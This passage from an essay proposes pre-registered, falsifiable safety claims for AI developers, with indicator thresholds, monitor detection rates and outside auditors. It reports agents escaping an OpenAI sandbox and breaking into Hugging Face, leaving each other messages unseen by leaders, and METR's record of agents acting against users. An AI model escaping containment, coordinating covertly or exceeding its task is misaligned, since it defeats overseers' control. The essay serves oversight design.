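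Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim is false if an indicator crosses its threshold, but can also be false when none of its indicators has. They list eleven ways the method could fail, including warnings that arrive too late for anyone to act. As a check, they propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. If an accident happens and none of the lower-level measurements had crossed its threshold, the engineers learn that they were measuring too little or the wrong things.

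Counting only accidents can also hide a growing danger. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety margins because nothing goes wrong. In their example, operators of an aircraft that taxis by itself might let it stray further from the centreline to get more aircraft through a busy runway. No accident follows, so nobody treats this as a violation, although a claim in the original safety case is now false. Denney and Pai therefore want a limit on how often each safeguard fails, as well as on runway accidents. Safeguards fail more often than aircraft leave the runway, so evidence about safeguards builds up sooner.

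*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for AI developers. Software would link indicators to the claims in a safety case. When an indicator crossed a set threshold, the software would prompt staff to review the claims that depended on it. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for a safety case about hacking ability. No leading AI company seems to have published a safety case that works this way.

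| Form | What the developer names in advance | What happens when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability | The developer adds safeguards or halts; only the claim that the model lacks the ability is disproved |
| List of defeaters | A reason for doubt | Usually nothing specified |
| Safety performance indicator | A measurement and a limit for one claim | The claim is false and the developer revises the argument |
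| Dynamic safety case | Indicators and the claims that depend on them | Staff review every affected claim |
| European model report | Conditions under which the justification would fail | The provider updates the report |
| Anthropic's risk reports | A more capable or riskier model | Anthropic publishes a new analysis |

### What a full entry would contain

An entry in a register of safety claims could combine the best features of these forms. The example below is for the invented company, which wants to resume its hacking exercises after the relay incident.

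| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | In hacking exercises on the practice networks, the agent takes a harmful action outside its task in at most 1 run per 1,000. The claim covers this model with its present tools and instructions. |
| Predicted rate | No more than about 3 such runs in 3,000 |
| Test and time window | The next 3,000 runs from 1 March, including any that staff stop early |
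| Detection probability | 60 per cent, measured by hiding transcripts of known harmful actions among those the monitor reads |
| Disconfirming condition | 6 or more detected runs with a confirmed harmful action |
| Excuses accepted in advance | The logs show that a person took the action. A misconfigured network is no excuse, and neither is the agent's belief that its target was simulated. |
| Who judges | Two outside reviewers who do not know the running total |
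| What follows | The company stops the exercises within a day and withdraws the claim. Within 30 days it publishes a revised safety case covering every claim that depended on this one. |
| Where the dated copy is held | With an outside auditor |

The entry should state that any reason for excluding failures also excludes uneventful runs, and it should specify how much weight a good result will carry. Otherwise the company could treat six incidents as a minor setback and five as proof of safety.

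The entry requires a revised safety case, so the company can't resume the exercises under the old claim just because engineers have closed a connection.

### Setting the line

The disconfirming condition depends on how often the company is willing to withdraw a true claim and how often it is willing to keep a false one. If incidents are rare and independent, the probability of detecting exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution,

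P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!,

where λ, the expected number of detections, is the number of runs × the true rate × the detection probability.

If every incident is detected and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of incidents in 3,000 runs is 3. The chance of 8 or more is about 1 per cent, so 8 is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the claim. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, the expected number is 15 and the chance of 8 or more is about 98 per cent.

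If the monitor catches only 60 per cent of incidents, the expected number of detected incidents at the claimed rate falls to 1.8. To keep the chance of a false alarm near 1 per cent, the company has to lower the line to 6. The chance of detecting a true rate of 5 in 1,000 is then about 88 per cent, compared with about 68 per cent if the line stayed at 8.

| True rate per 1,000 runs | Chance of disproof: full detection, line at 8 | Chance of disproof: 60 per cent detection, line at 6 |
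|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 68% | 45% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |

In the second row, an agent that misbehaves at twice the claimed rate would still pass about three times in four with perfect detection, and more often with the weaker monitor. A company whose agent passed could fairly say that a rate of 5 in 1,000 was now unlikely, but it would have very little new evidence against a rate of 2 in 1,000.

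A result just below the threshold for disproof can still be evidence against the claim. With perfect detection, 5 incidents would not disprove the claim, but they would be about 1.6 times as likely at a rate of 2 in 1,000 as at 1 in 1,000. The company should keep the claim, publish the count and lower its confidence somewhat.

These calculations assume independent runs, but AI agents have shared accounts and messages. Suppose incidents come in groups of four because each agent that misbehaves draws in three others. With perfect detection and a true average of 1 incident per 1,000 runs, the chance of reaching 8 incidents, and so of the company withdrawing a true claim, rises from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The company can avoid this by isolating the runs or by setting the threshold in groups instead of single incidents, but it has to choose before the test, because afterwards it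 could too easily excuse a bad result by counting four incidents as one.

The time window matters for a similar reason. An agent with a true rate of 3 in 1,000 would pass the test with perfect detection about 32 per cent of the time. If the company could run the test three times and report only the best result, it could report a pass about 69 per cent of the time. Heart researchers lost the same freedom to choose which result to report when they had to name their main outcome in advance.

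### An entry for OpenAI's restart in July 2026

A natural time for OpenAI to write an entry would have been just before it resumed evaluations on 7 July 2026, when it was about to rely on its repaired package server. The claim might have been that agents could not reach the internet except to fetch approved software. A single confirmed connection to anywhere else would have disproved it, and the evaluations would have stopped until someone explained the connection.

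The three failed escape attempts on 6 July only weakly supported this claim. Even if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, all three would fail about half the time. The escape on 8 July would have disproved the claim, about three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

Stating what would disprove the claim would have been useless without a way to detect the escape, so estimating the chance of detection might have helped more than anything else in the entry. Staff could have made a harmless outbound connection by an unapproved route to see whether anyone noticed.

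Anyone writing this entry now knows how the agents got out, so the entry's good fit with the incident is no evidence that the method works. A fairer test uses only what OpenAI's staff could have known on 6 July. The claim about internet access passes because the sandbox had always depended on it. Escapes were also a known kind of failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had published 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

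A condition about agents leaving each other messages is harder to justify, because the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board. Including it would probably credit OpenAI with knowledge it only gained later.

The entry might also have failed in practice. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop the run on 27 June might have explained away an outside connection too. That is a reason to decide the consequence in advance. Outsiders don't know how many harmless connections would have triggered the rule in an ordinary week. If there were dozens, staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

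### Objections and replies

The most serious incidents may be ones that nobody foresaw. A company can partly deal with this by writing conditions about results instead of causes. The claim "Our tests harm nobody outside the company" covers routes to harm that nobody has imagined, although the harm has to happen before it disproves the claim. A company can also predict how often incidents will be of a kind missing from its list of hazards, in the spirit of Ratiu and colleagues' indicators about indicators. Suppose it expects about one in ten. If four of the next ten are, its way of finding hazards is probably worse than it thought, because the chance of four or more would be only about 1 per cent if its estimate were right.

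Neither method can directly test a claim that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, since by the rule of three that would take millions of trials. Companies can only test claims about more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as escapes and missed alerts. How well those events predict a catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

Companies also rewrite their commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be a good reason to change the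 policy, but it isn't evidence that the models are safer. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in less than five months.

Developers sometimes have to rewrite these conditions, because tests saturate and definitions turn out to be faulty. Chambers and Tzavella accept that researchers may depart from a registered plan if they clearly separate the planned analysis from later ones. A developer could similarly apply the old condition to any test already under way and publish the result under both the old and new conditions. If a model failed the old condition and passed the new one, readers could judge whether the change was reasonable.

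A company under pressure to stay below a limit may game it by training the agent on the test scenarios, counting fewer actions as harmful or letting its monitor deteriorate. An outside auditor can keep some scenarios secret and agree on examples of harmful actions beforehand, but also has to keep measuring the detection probability. If that probability fell from 60 to 30 per cent and the line stayed at 6, the test would catch a true rate of 5 in 1,000 only about 30 per cent of the time. Another check, from UL 4600, is to compare early indicators with later incidents. If an indicator keeps improving but incidents don't become rarer, it has probably stopped measuring the danger.

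Most of an entry is harmless to publish, including the claim, the number of runs and the consequence. Other parts could help attackers, particularly if they reveal what a monitor misses. The company can give those parts to an auditor and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that would be different if anyone changed the text. The company could still deposit ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so the auditor needs a complete, numbered list of them.

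Finally, companies will be tempted to choose conditions they are almost sure to avoid. This is probably the hardest problem to prevent, but companies can't easily hide it if they have to publish how likely the test is to catch a false claim. Suppose the invented company had perfect detection and set the line at 20 instead of 8. A true rate of 5 in 1,000 would then have only about a 12 per cent chance of reaching the line. Passing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, no better than the quiet month in the earlier worked example, so readers could give it little credit.

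Honest developers also need protection from false alarms. If a developer registers 100 true and independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. A single failure should therefore be a reason to withdraw and investigate that claim, but not to dismiss the whole safety case as worthless. A developer that fears public disgrace after any failure will register only claims that cannot fail.

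### What outside auditors could hold

An auditor could hold the dated entries, the secret test scenarios and the key showing which transcripts contain planted incidents. It could also choose the reviewers and publish the result without the company's approval. This would provide outside review of the plan and guaranteed publication, which registered reports have and ordinary pre-registration lacks.

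The auditor would also need the original records. With only the entry, it could confirm that nobody had changed the wording, but it would depend on the company for the number of incidents. NASA's flight reviewers were in a similar position when they relied on the project teams' analysis. The Decoder reports that, for serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. An auditor with that access could also test an excuse by replaying the incident without the circumstance that the company blames.

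Auditors could examine the decision-makers as well as the documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that whoever approves an AI system should show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument, and should list what they don't understand. Before a test of the system, an auditor could ask an executive which result would make them withhold approval, and record the answer. The researchers have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

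Medicine soon stopped relying on researchers to register trials voluntarily. A 1997 law led to the American public registry of clinical trials, and major journals later refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. AI companies don't need a journal's permission to release a model, so pressure to state in advance what would disprove their safety claims would have to come from regulators, insurers or large customers. The EU's AI Office is well placed to start, because providers that sign the code already have to send it the conditions under which their safety justifications would fail. It could ask them to add a number, a detection probability and a deadline to each condition.
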